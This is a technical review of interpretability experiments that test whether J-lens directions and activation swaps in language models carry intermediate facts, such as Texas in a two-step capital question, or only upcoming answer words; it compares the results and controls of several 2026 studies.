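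For each model, they took the prompts that it answered correctly and erased one J-lens direction at every token position. In Qwen, the erasure covered layers 24 to 48. In Ouro it covered the middle layers of the last three loops, and in Huginn three stretches of the later computation. They chose the direction of the answer, of an unrelated word, or of what they call the argument, the concept that the question is about. The number of answers that stayed correct was:

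| Erased direction | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argument | 26 of 36 (72%) | 30 of 42 (71%) | 17 of 28 (61%) |
| Answer | 19 of 36 (53%) | 8 of 42 (19%) | 0 of 28 (0%) |
| Unrelated word | 36 of 36 (100%) | 42 of 42 (100%) | 28 of 28 (100%) |

The last row shows that the damage depends on which word the experimenter picks. But a state probably has only a small component along an unrelated word's direction, so the row doesn't show that erasing an equal amount of activation is harmless.

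In Ouro and Huginn, erasing the answer did far more damage than erasing the argument. In Qwen, the difference was 19 percentage points, which could be due to chance because the margin of error is about 22 points if we treat the two rows as independent samples. A version of Ouro with further training in reasoning gave similar results to the original, keeping 66% of its answers when the argument was erased and 26% when the answer was erased.

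These results support the answer-token reading less than they seem to. Wang and Reid erased the answer direction again at every layer in the range, so a model that computed "Austin" from the fact within that range would lose it immediately. It would then have to recompute the answer after the erasure stopped, and the three models had different numbers of layers left for this. Qwen has 15 layers left after layer 48 and Ouro about seven, while Huginn's last stretch ends close to the output. The results of 53%, 19% and 0% follow the same order. Wang and Reid instead attribute the order to how directly an experimenter can read words from each model's intermediate states, which also fits the results for these three models.

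The argument also differs from a bridge entity. The prompts appear to come from their repeat of an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, since the numbers of correct answers match. In the original experiment, the argument is a word in the prompt, such as "France" in "the capital of France is", so erasing it corresponds to erasing Dallas, not the bridge entity Texas. The edits also left any overlap between the argument and answer directions in place. J-lens directions for related words can overlap a lot. In Ouro, the average cosine was 0.36 between two countries and 0.67 between two months. At a cosine of 0.67, projecting one month's direction out of another's would keep only 55% of its squared length.

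The same experiments show that erasing something the model needs can leave its answers unchanged. When Wang and Reid erased the argument in Ouro's second loop alone, all 42 answers survived, which they attribute to later loops rebuilding the argument from the context. They then removed the ten J-lens directions that together best approximated the state at each position in that loop, and only six answers survived. Removing the directions of ten random words in all three loops left 88% of answers intact. A null result from erasing a single answer direction may therefore mean that later layers have rebuilt it. Unlike Gurnee and colleagues, Wang and Reid filtered out only strings that aren't words, so the ten chosen directions could include the answer's own. This means the wider ablation doesn't show whether the damage came from losing the fact or the answer.

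### When the answer span and the content subspace both matter

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, used a copy projection in a different setting, where researchers ask a language model to answer as an imagined person with given traits. They found that a trait also changes answers to unrelated questions, which they call leakage. For example, a model playing someone who likes risk prefers a brightly coloured phone case. They looked for the part of the residual stream that causes leakage.

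Here the persona corresponds to Texas, and the answer is a rating from 1 to 7. The erasure uses the usual formula, but replaces the mean with a matched state, taken from the same layer and position when the model answers the same question without a persona.

Ren and colleagues applied it from the question to the answer, at every layer from 65% of the model's depth to the end. They fitted a four-dimensional content subspace to the shifts in the state caused by certain style personas, which never mention risk, using separate halves of the questions for fitting and testing. For the answer span, they took a four-dimensional subspace from the unembedding rows of the seven rating words.

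The table shows the share of the leakage that each erasure removed. A value of 1 means the ratings returned to their level without a persona, and higher values mean they went past it.

| Model | Content subspace | Answer span alone | Content subspace after projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.13 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.37 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.35 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
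| OLMo-2-32B | 1.10 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.14 |

Erasing random four-dimensional subspaces reduced the leakage by 0.01 or less. Ren and colleagues left Gemma-2 out of their final count because erasing one of its subspaces changed ratings for an unrelated persona by 0.103, just over their limit of 0.10. In the other four models, erasing the content subspace still removed the leakage after the answer span was projected out of it, so the effect didn't depend on the directions in that span. But erasing the answer span alone also removed the leakage in all four, so Ren and colleagues rejected the stronger claim that the effect is independent of the answer.

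However, the result for the answer span is close to guaranteed. The scores of the seven ratings are dot products between their rows and the rescaled final vector. The erasure continued through the last layer and replaced the component in the answer span with the one from the run without a persona. If the span had covered all seven rows, this would have restored the original ratings almost by arithmetic alone, whatever the model had computed beforehand. The span has only four dimensions, so the guarantee is approximate, which may be why the values range from 0.84 to 1.07. The persona can change a rating only by changing the scores of the rating words, even under the content reading. A better test would have been to erase the answer span only in earlier layers, leaving the model several layers to recover.

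The result after projection is more informative, but some information about the coming rating may have survived the projection. Seven rows can span up to seven dimensions, so a four-dimensional answer span may leave out part of what they encode. Ren and colleagues also used the raw rows at every layer, and these fit less well at layers further from the output.

The results of a related experiment are harder to attribute to the rating words. Ren and colleagues built another subspace for the leakage, this time projecting out the directions through which the persona affects questions about risk. Erasing this subspace removed 56% to 86% of the leakage in the five models and kept 91% to 99% of the persona's intended effect on risk questions. An edit that only blocked the rating words would have reduced the intended effect as well as the leakage, because both kinds of question have the same seven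 possible answers.

The subspace doesn't seem to encode the persona in general, though. When the model chose between two options instead of giving a rating, erasing the same subspaces removed only 13% to 31% of the leakage. If later layers read the persona from this subspace for every kind of question, the answer format should have mattered less. The subspace may encode something broader than the upcoming digit but narrower than a fact about the persona that the model can use for any question, such as a tendency to rate bold options highly.

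### The objection that J-lens directions mix concepts with coming words

A J-lens direction for "Texas" is defined as the direction that makes the model more likely to output "Texas" at the current position or later. It may therefore partly represent a word the model is about to output, even when the experimenter intends it to represent the fact. Two mathematical analyses from 2026 make this objection more precise.

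In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how much each pair of positions contributes to the average J, using the squared size of the Jacobian from the earlier position to the later one. A small fraction of the pairs accounted for most of the total, and these formed two patterns. In one, a position mainly affects the output at or just after itself, which amounts to predicting the next token. In the other, a few positions affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues associate these positions with concepts. On this account, the "Texas" direction adds together "the next word is Texas" and "Texas matters for the rest of the text".

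The paper tried to separate the lens's ability to predict the next token from its ability to show intermediate concepts, either by keeping only the pairs of nearby positions or by removing them. Neither worked well, as the two abilities tended to rise and fall together, and the paper leaves a cleaner separation to future work.

Yan and colleagues also prove that if the states h were Gaussian, J would equal the slope of the linear function of h that best predicts the average upcoming final state. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reject this as an explanation of real models because their states have heavy tails and a few enormous values. They also note that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them.

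According to the paper, the average J favours directions for which three quantities have a large product: the size of the effect on the final state, its agreement across later positions, and its agreement across contexts. For example, a direction with an effect of size 3 and agreements of 0.9 and 0.9 has a product of 2.43, so J preserves it better than a direction with an effect of size 10 and agreements of 0.2 and 0.5, which has a product of 1.

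Averaging could make facts harder to find. It preserves the effect of a direction that always promotes the same word. But if a model uses its representation of Texas flexibly, the effect depends on the question, which may call for "Austin", a nickname or a postal abbreviation. Averaging would then weaken the part of the representation that the content reading is about.

Ostrow and colleagues also derive how a token's direction depends on what the average preserves. Any matrix J turns a step along each of several input directions vᵢ into a step along an output direction uᵢ, σᵢ times as long. The J-lens direction for a token with unembedding row w is then

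Jᵀw = Σᵢ σᵢ (uᵢ · w) vᵢ

Every token's J-lens direction is a weighted sum of the same input directions, and only the weights differ between tokens. Suppose there are two input directions, with σ₁ = 4 and σ₂ = 1. Let the row for "Texas" have dot products of 0.6 and 0.8 with the output directions, and the row for "Austin" 0.6 and −0.8. The cosine between the rows is −0.28. The J-lens directions are (2.4, 0.8) and (2.4, −0.8), and their cosine is 0.8. Tokens with dissimilar rows can therefore have J-lens directions that overlap heavily. A copy projection along the "Austin" direction would then keep only 36% of the squared length of the "Texas" direction, as in the earlier example. This is a good reason to report the share kept for both the raw row and the J-lens direction.

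Gurnee and colleagues reply to part of the objection when they describe their method. They argue that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with the way that prompt uses the concept, and that averaging over many contexts isolates the general disposition.

For example, suppose a hidden state has one number for the fact that the U.S. state is Texas and another for the word "Austin". In a prompt that asks for the capital, raising either number by one raises the score of "Austin" by one, so the Jacobian from that prompt alone gives "Austin" the direction (1, 1), an equal mixture of fact and word. If the word has the same effect in every prompt, but the fact affects the score only in the one prompt in 100 that asks for a capital, the average direction is (0.01, 1). Projecting out that average direction would remove almost none of the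 fact.

The reply works well for uses that are rare in ordinary text, but it doesn't help with regular associations. If mentioning Texas makes "Austin" more likely in many contexts, the average retains that overlap. The average also doesn't separate next-word prediction from concepts that matter later, since both contribute in most prompts. Gurnee and colleagues tried a version of the lens that uses only effects at the present position, and it gave the same qualitative results. This fits Yan and colleagues' finding that the two parts are hard to separate.

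Gurnee and colleagues also have some evidence that a J-lens direction does more than make the model say a word. They told a model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for a word such as "lightning" throughout the user's message. In most trials, the model named the right word when it reported the thought, and did not say it earlier in its reply. But a model that stored the word and copied it out on request would behave the same way. In swaps on two-step questions, the correct output is a different word from the one inserted, so copying alone can't produce it.

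## Rescue with a fact that needs another step of computation

If an experimenter inserts the representation of California into the Dallas run and the model outputs "Sacramento", the model can't have simply copied the inserted word. An output that follows from the inserted fact is therefore the best evidence that the representation carries content, as long as the inserted vector didn't already contain "Sacramento".

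Such a trial can use a donor prompt with a different question. Gurnee and colleagues used no donor runs in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They built their edits from J-lens directions, which are the same for every prompt, so there was no second run that could supply a finished answer.

### Swapping the intermediate concept

Let v_T and v_C be the J-lens directions for "Texas" and "California" at one layer, and let c_T and c_C be the amounts of each that together best fit the state h. The swap exchanges the two amounts:

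edited state = h + (c_T − c_C)(v_C − v_T)

If the state contains 6 units of "Texas" and 1 unit of "California", the edit removes 5 units of "Texas" and adds 5 units of "California". The part of the state at right angles to both directions stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every token position and across a band of layers, which makes it harder for the model to recover the original concept from an unedited copy.

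One prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word isn't in the prompt. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the top answer to "6". Another prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long". In both cases, the model output a word that the edit had not inserted.

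A larger test used 50 two-step prompts, with each replacement picked at random from the same category as the true intermediate. The answer that fits the replacement became the top output in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. With 50 prompts, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the gap between the models could be due to chance. A disrupted model might output "6" by luck, because few numbers of legs are plausible, but it would rarely produce the matching answer across 50 different questions. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that the swap also works on the running example, changing "Austin" to "Sacramento", at least at the word "Dallas" in Gemma-3-4B-it.

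### One swap in many questions

An edit that only inserted an answer word would push the model towards that word on every prompt. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts about different facts for one named item, such as "the capital of France is" and "France is on the continent of". The same edit, replacing "France" with "China", produced China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt.

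The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 pairs of items per question, for a total of 192 trials. The swap made the correct new answer rank first in 76 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Doubling the strength turns 6 units of one concept and 1 of the other into −4 and 11.

The normal swap worked in 42 of 48 country trials, 34 of 96 month and animal trials, and none of the 48 number trials. The best predictor of success was how strongly the original concept's direction was present in the unedited state. This matters because the swap moves only the difference between the two concepts' strengths, which is 0.2 units when the state has 0.5 units of "France" and 0.3 units of "China". After most failed swaps, the model still gave its original answer, but the new answer often ranked higher than before.

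Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-lens directions, or its working representation of "four" may not line up with the J-lens direction for that token. Poor alignment also explains failures for names that span several tokens. The J-lens has no single direction for "Tchaikovsky", so they estimated one by averaging states from passages that lead up to the name. When they swapped it for a "Beethoven" direction estimated the same way, the model changed its answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". A failed J-lens swap may therefore mean only that the direction matched the concept poorly.

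Unlike the Dallas prompt, these prompts name the country, so swapping the country direction at every position is close to rewriting the prompt. A successful swap shows that many different operations use the country direction as input, but not that the model had inferred the country.

*Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (2026) quantifies the comparison between questions. A changed answer doesn't show how much of the normal response the edit reproduced, so the paper replaces the name in the receiving question itself and uses the resulting change as a reference. One example replaces the name SLIB with JDeveloper, a program whose developer is Oracle Corporation and whose programming language is Java. If the edit copies an answer, the transferred change should push both the developer question and the language question towards "Oracle Corporation", whereas a change that depends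 on the question would push each towards its own answer. In the Dallas case, the reference would be the change in scores from writing "Oakland" in the capital question.

### The language of a passage and the length of a line

In two further experiments, Gurnee and colleagues varied what the model had to do with a fact that the text implies but never states. The first used eight short passages. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, which copying could explain. But its answer also changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the question asked for a famous author in that language. Similarly, "Hola" became "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. Across the eight passages, answers followed the swap in nearly every trial, both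 for questions about the fact itself and for those that needed another step.

The swap had almost no effect on two other tasks. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence, so the edit didn't simply damage the model. The result also shows that a swap can have little effect on a task even when the task depends on the swapped fact. A model can't continue a Spanish passage without using the fact that it is Spanish, so it presumably read the language from another part of the state.

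The other experiment used 11 passages with lines of roughly equal length. A model that continues such a text has to track the number of characters per line to know where to break the line. While the model continued the text, no numbers appeared among the top J-lens readings, and swapping numbers did not move the line break. When asked for the count, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared among the top readings. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped every number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties, and the answer became "65", one less than the 66 expected from an exact swap.

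They also asked for the first letter of the count. The unedited model answered "F", for forty-six, and the same swap changed the answer to "S". This trial is particularly good because the inserted directions stand for numbers but the output is a letter. Numbers appeared at more positions than when they asked for the count itself, although the model never had to output one. The letter doesn't show which number the model used, since "seventy" also begins with "S".

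### Whether the inserted vector already contains the answer

The change from "8" to "6" rules out copying only if the "ant" direction doesn't overlap with the "6" direction. Gurnee and colleagues raise this objection, since J-lens directions for related words can overlap. To test it, they swapped the answers directly, "8" for "6", and compared the depths at which the two edits took effect.

Suppose the state contains 10 units of "spider", and each unit of "spider" includes 0.2 units of "8", while each unit of "ant" includes 0.2 units of "6". The state then has 2 units of "8" before the model has worked out any answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" or "8" for "6" turns these into 2 units of "6". If later layers used only the answer word, the two swaps would have the same effect at every layer. In the experiment, swapping the intermediate (the animal, in this example) took effect earlier than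 swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, or about 11 layers in a 64-layer model.

This is good evidence against a simple overlap between the two directions, but it does not fully rule out the objection. In the example, the two edits match because "spider" includes as much "8" as "ant" includes "6". If only "ant" included its answer, swapping the numbers would change nothing in the early layers, while swapping the animals would still insert some "6". Choosing replacements at random should mostly cancel out such differences. However, the comparison uses only trials in which swapping the intermediate succeeded, and this selection may favour replacements that include more of their own answer.

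The inserted vector could also contain the answer in another form. Inserting the "ant" direction may also insert the information that ants have six legs, encoded along directions unrelated to the output word "6". Similarly, inserting the "China" direction could also insert Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Later layers would then only have to select the attribute that the question asks for. The answer-token reading would still be wrong, because the attribute that is output would depend on the question. But the intermediate fact and its consequence would have been inserted together, which the timing comparison can't detect.

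Other work finds the same order of events. In a model trained on two-step questions, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found strong evidence of the bridge entity by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer rose only after that. However, *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) followed chains of entities and found that the representation of the next entity grows while that of the current one persists. A donor state from such a depth would contain both the fact and part of its consequence.

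A more direct control would be the copy projection, which removes the directions for "8" and "6" from both animal directions before repeating the swap. Another is to take the inserted state from a sentence that doesn't pose a question. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) did this for models that had learned a new fact through further training. These models could state the new fact but often failed on two-step questions that depend on it. In 25% to 56% of their errors under two of the training methods, they answered with the intermediate fact, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state. Training had apparently stored the fact as a word to output, so the next step couldn't use it.

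The state at the position of the intermediate fact was then replaced with the original model's state for the right entity, read from a sentence of the form "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5, this raised the share of correct answers from between 21% and 28% to about 55%. States for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The donor sentence contains no question and so no finished answer, although a state for "Japan" may still include well-known facts about the country.

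In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that imply a country without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Erasing the "France" direction in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Erasing it in earlier layers hardly affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. If the early direction only promoted the word "France", erasing it should have made that mistake less common.

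### How much of the representation lies along word directions

The swaps so far changed only the directions for one or two words. To test whether other parts of the state also support the next step, Gurnee and colleagues estimated a fuller representation of each intermediate. For each intermediate, they averaged states over prompts that hint at it in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. Because the questions vary, no single answer word should contribute much to each intermediate's average.

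They split the result into two parts. One was the best approximation by a combination of 25 J-lens directions in positive amounts, which they call the J-space component. It accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the variance. The remainder contained everything else. They then swapped each part separately in 90 two-step prompts:

| Part swapped | New answer on top |
| --- | --- |
| J-lens directions of the two names | 60% |
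| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space amounts fixed | 6% |

In the last row, the intermediate's J-space amounts were held at their values from the unedited run. This stopped later layers from using the remainder to rebuild the new concept along the word directions. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared, so the remainder seems to work mainly by changing the amounts along those directions. But part of the drop may occur because fixing the amounts also keeps supplying the original concept, which competes with the new one.

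A simple reporting test, in which the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it, gave a similar pattern. Swapping the J-lens directions brought the new item into the top five outputs in 88% of trials. Using only the J-space component of a separately estimated concept vector did so in 59%, and using the remainder did so in 5%, which fell to zero when the J-space amounts were held fixed. Copying would explain the reporting result, because the inserted word is also the correct output, but in the two-step prompts the same kind of direction led to a different word. The representation that the next step uses therefore seems to lie close to the output direction for the intermediate's name, "Texas". This is compatible with the content reading, since the answer-token reading concerns the direction for the answer, "Austin".

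### Restoring a country and restoring its capital

In their grey-image experiment, Huang and Wang asked Qwen3-VL-8B for the capital of a flag's country, which lets us directly compare restoring the fact with restoring the answer. The sufficiency test inserted a component from the flag run into the grey-image run, and the necessity test did the reverse. They counted only cases in which the model was right with the flag and wrong with the grey image.

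The component lay along directions for either the capital, which is the answer, or the country, which is one step away from the answer. One way of choosing the directions used word forms, which are the name's spellings, inflections and translations. The other searched the whole vocabulary for the directions that best rebuild what distinguishes one flag's state from those of other flags. For Canada, this search added words such as "maple".

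| Directions | Inserting the component restores the capital | Replacing it destroys the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital, widest set of word forms | Always | Much more often than with narrower sets |
| Capital, 15 to 35 directions from the search | Almost always | More often with larger sets |
| Country, word forms | Rarely | Almost never |
| Country, 35 directions from the search | In about 85% of cases | In a small minority of cases |

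Only the results for the country are relevant to the content reading. They suggest that the name alone is not enough for the model to compute the capital, which required a wider set of directions.

However, the 85% may include some help from the answer word. The donor run answered the same question, so its state contained "Ottawa" as well as Canada. Huang and Wang excluded the capital's tokens from the search when they changed one country's answer to another's, but they don't mention doing so for the grey-image test. Even where they excluded those tokens, the remaining directions may overlap with the directions for those tokens.

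With the exclusion in place, five directions per country were enough to change nearly every answer to the capital of the donor's country, while the widest set of word forms changed fewer than half. Both readings predict these changes, because here too the donor had answered the capital question. Varying the depth of the edit separates the readings better. Huang and Wang edited windows of 3, 5 or 9 consecutive layers at different positions in the model. When the question asked for the country itself, all three widths worked about equally well late in the model. When it asked for the capital, wider windows still worked clearly better in late layers. The content reading predicts this, because an edit to the country has to reach layers where the model hasn't yet computed the capital. If the component had only carried the capital, editing three late layers should have worked about as well as editing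 nine.

Huang and Wang repeated both tests for the country in nine models from three families, using 25 directions per country. In each family, necessity fell as the models grew. Sufficiency rose with size in the Gemma and DeepSeek models but fell in the Qwen models. Larger models may have more copies of the country's representation, or more ways to produce the capital without it.

In 40 cases with a longer chain, the question asked for something about the capital, such as its region or airport code. Replacing Canada with Greece changed "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". For every set of directions tested, replacing the components for both the country and the capital worked more often than replacing the country alone, presumably because later steps can still use what remains of the old capital when only the country changes. Some edits produced neither the original answer nor the intended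 one. For example, replacing Denmark with Jamaica changed the airport code "CPH" to "SIN", Singapore's code, instead of "KIN".

### A swapped state that determines 24 further steps

Capitals and numbers of legs are fixed facts, which a model could store together with the country or the animal. It can't do this when the next step depends on a rule first given in the prompt. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers on such rules. Each prompt described a randomly generated machine with four, six or eight states. A table gave the next state and an output symbol for every combination of current state and input symbol. The model then read 32 input symbols and had to report the machine's final state and output.

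Suppose, for example, that the input 0 leaves the machine in its current state and the input 1 switches it between A and B. After eight inputs, the recipient's machine is in A and the donor's is in B. The next three inputs are 1, 0 and 1 in both runs. The recipient's machine would normally go through B, B and A. If the donor's vector makes the model continue from B, the recipient's machine should go through A, A and B.

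The models worked out one position per loop, so the eighth position first became correct at loop 8. Zhou and colleagues replaced the recipient run's vector at that position and loop with the donor run's. The two runs had the same table and later inputs but different earlier inputs. In 237 of 256 pairs, the donor's and recipient's continuations differed, so a model that ignored the edit would fail. In each of ten models, all 237 recipient runs gave the correct state and output for the donor's continuation at all 24 remaining positions.

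The donor's vector can't have contained those 24 answers, because they depend on inputs that come later. The model must have applied the table to something in the inserted vector. But the edit replaced all 128 numbers in the vector, so it doesn't show which directions mattered. The vector might hold the machine's current state, or a record of the first eight inputs from which the model can work out that state. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the vector is sufficient.

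They also found that an answer can be readable before later positions can use the vector that contains it. In models trained to keep their answers over many loops, they froze each position's vector at the loop where its answer first became readable. Accuracy at the final position fell from 100% to about 4%, but it was 99.8% when they waited two more loops before freezing. In the swap experiment, the inserted vector could keep changing after the edit. But an experimenter who freezes an inserted component too early may see a failure even though the component contains the right fact.

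### When the model may have memorised a shortcut

A model can also answer a two-step question without using the intermediate fact. Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so a model could have learned a direct link between them. Swapping Texas for California in the subspace would then leave the answer as "Austin", even if the subspace encoded the state perfectly. A failed rescue could therefore mean that the model used the direct link, that the subspace doesn't encode the state, or that the edit was too weak.

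A shortcut is less of a problem when the rescue succeeds. The link from Dallas favours "Austin", so it can't explain why the answer changes to "Sacramento" when the two state names are swapped. But a shortcut can explain the change when the whole hidden state is patched in from the Oakland run, because that hidden state also contains the name "Oakland", which may have its own link to Sacramento. The same applies to a check on Qwen2.5-7B in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), where replacing the whole hidden state of a city's name changed the capital in 82% to 84% of prompts.

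The closest evidence on how often models use the intermediate step comes from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026). An attribution graph traces which internal features contributed to the output for one prompt. The study used 100 two-step capital questions, half with a US state as the intermediate and half with a country. An automatic method found features for the intermediate in 97 of the graphs, and human reviewers found them in two of the remaining three. Suppressing these features made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely.

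So models that rely entirely on a shortcut seem to be rare on such questions, but a direct link may still contribute alongside the intermediate step. If suppressing Texas lowered the probability of "Austin" from 0.80 to 0.30, the remaining 0.30 could come from a direct link or from parts of the Texas representation that the edit missed.

Random tables, like those in Mazaheri's experiment and in the machines of Zhou and colleagues, avoid the problem because the model can't have memorised the answers. With known facts, an experimenter can first erase the Texas component and keep only the prompts on which "Austin" disappears but survives the erasure of a random subspace. If inserting California then fails on these prompts, the failure can't be due to a shortcut that works by itself. However, this selection also discards prompts for which the model stores Texas in a second place.

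## The same word at two positions and at different depths

Gurnee and colleagues swapped one intermediate concept for another at every token position at once, so their results don't show where the model uses the concept. In "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", an experimenter may find "Texas" in the vectors at both "Dallas" and "is", the last token, where the model produces its answer. The experiments in *MicroLens* edit a single vector. Replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" makes the model answer "Sacramento", while the same swap at "is" makes it answer "California".

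### Texas at "Dallas" and at "is"

The experiments used Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. The model correctly answered 25 of 46 questions about US cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere, and the analysis included only those correctly answered questions. Most of its errors gave the intermediate answer instead of the final one, such as "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa.

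At the city's position, the US state was among the J-lens's top five words from a median layer of 7 onwards. At the last token, the state entered the top five at layer 23 and the capital at layer 27. These readings alone suggest that the model moves Texas to the last token and works out Austin there.

The edits point to a different account. Let t and c be the J-lens directions for "Texas" and "California", each scaled to length one. The swap is

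edited state = h − (h · t)t + s|h · t|c

where s sets the strength. If the state contains 5 units of "Texas" and s is 4, the edit removes those 5 units and adds 20 units of "California". With this strength, the new capital became the answer in the following shares of pairs:

| Swap | US cities | Other cities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State or country, at the city, J-lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| State or country, at the city, unembedding rows | 38% | 25% |
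| Name of the city, at the city, J-lens directions | 65% | 85% |
| State or country, at the last token, J-lens directions | at most 8% | at most 22% |

The best layers for the first row were 21 and 18. Random edits never worked, and copying the whole vector from the other city's prompt did about as well as the J-lens swap.

The third row is some evidence against the earlier concern that the component might carry only the city's name. If it did, swapping "Dallas" for "Oakland" should have worked at least as well as swapping the states. It worked less often, so by these layers the later positions seem to depend more on the state than on the city's name.

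At the last token, the "California" direction seems to mainly affect the score of the word "California". This fits the model's usual mistake of naming the state instead of its capital. "Texas" may be present at "is" as an alternative answer that normally scores lower than "Austin", although the experiments didn't test this directly.

The order in which words become readable can also mislead. For cities outside the US, the capital appeared at the last token no later than the country in 77% of cases. *MicroLens* compares this to a memorised link from city to capital. But swapping the country at the city's position changed the answer in 98% of pairs, so the country does influence the answer. The capital might appear early at the last token because the model works it out before the information arrives there.

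### The handoff

Whole-state patches show the layer at which the answer stops depending on the vector at the city name and starts depending on the vector at the last token, "is". Copying the vector at "Oakland" into the position of "Dallas" changes the answer at any layer up to 24 and has no effect from layer 25 on. Copying the vector at "is" changes the answer only from layer 25 on. *MicroLens* calls this change the handoff.

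In a transformer, an edit to the vector at "Dallas" can reach "is" only through attention in the layers above the edit. Once the vector at "is" contains the information needed for the answer, the vector at "Dallas" no longer affects the answer, even if an experimenter can still read "Texas" from it.

The handoff comes earlier when the question needs only one step. In prompts that name a country and ask for its capital, copying the vector for Japan into the position of "Russia" produced "Tokyo" up to layer 21, but from layer 22 the answer stayed "Moscow".

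Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, found the same pattern in four other models, using one-step questions about capitals, past tenses, chemical symbols and the like. In early layers, patching the position of the named item transferred the donor's answer in 90% to 100% of trials, while patching the last token did so in about 2%. In late layers, the rates were 2% to 4% and 88% to 97%. The depth of the change differed between models:

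| Model | Layers in the model | Handoff | Share of depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B-it, one step | 34 | 21–22 | 62–65% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it, two steps | 34 | 24–25 | 71–74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 18–20 | 64–71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 20–22 | 63–69% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 24–26 | 75–81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 32 | 89% |

An edit at 80% of the depth would therefore come too late at the entity's position in Gemma and both Llama models, but not in Qwen. Experimenters need to measure the depth of the handoff for each model and type of question.

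### Two directions for the same word

*MicroLens* also compares the two ways of estimating a word's direction, the raw unembedding row and the J-lens direction. Each suits a different kind of edit. The researchers used prompts with five worked examples followed by a new item, such as five countries with their capitals and then "France". One edit was the swap at the new item's position, with a strength of 2. The other was a push at the last token:

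pushed state = h + |h|d

Here d is the direction for the desired output, scaled to length one, so the push is as long as the state. The table gives the first layer from which each push made the desired word the top prediction in at least 90% of cases. It also gives the success rates of the J-lens swap at its best layer and of a whole-state patch at the same position.

| Task | Push with unembedding row | Push with J-lens direction | J-lens swap | Whole-state patch |
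| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country to capital | layer 7 | layer 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | layer 6 | layer 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | layer 7 | layer 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | layer 8 | layer 27 | 1% | 88% |

For the first two tasks, swaps using the unembedding rows succeeded in only 2% and 16% of pairs at the layers where the J-lens swap worked best. So the unembedding row sets what the last token outputs, while the J-lens direction changes the information that later tokens draw on.

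Pushing along the row works because most of a large component in that direction reaches the unembedding matrix, and its effect doesn't require any processing by the layers in between.

The reason the J-lens push fails is less obvious, because the J-lens direction is the one along which a small step raises a word's score most on average. But a push as long as the state isn't a small step, and the last token isn't an average position. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) defines J so that it adds up a vector's effects at its own position and at all later positions. Effects on later positions have to pass through attention, and the last token has no later positions. When Murphy and Brostow steer a model towards a word, they add the J-lens direction at every position from the sixteenth onwards, which allows it to affect later tokens.

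For the same word, the two directions are almost at right angles in early layers and become similar only near the output. The cosines below are averages over 203 words. The last column gives the fraction of the J-lens direction's squared length that remains after projecting out the row, using the earlier formula of one minus the squared cosine.

| Layer | Cosine | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
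| 8 | 0.06 | 99.6% |
| 20 | 0.31 | 90% |
| 27 | 0.51 | 74% |
| 33 | 0.79 | 38% |

At layer 8, a copy projection that removes only the row for "Austin" leaves the J-lens direction for "Austin" almost untouched. A rescue that survives this projection could still be supplying "Austin" in a form that later tokens can use, so the projection should remove both directions.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar crossover with a different alternative to the unembedding row, the difference between two tools' average states. In the middle layers, this difference changed a model's choice among 15 tools more often than the unembedding rows for the tools' names did. Near the output, the rows changed it more often.

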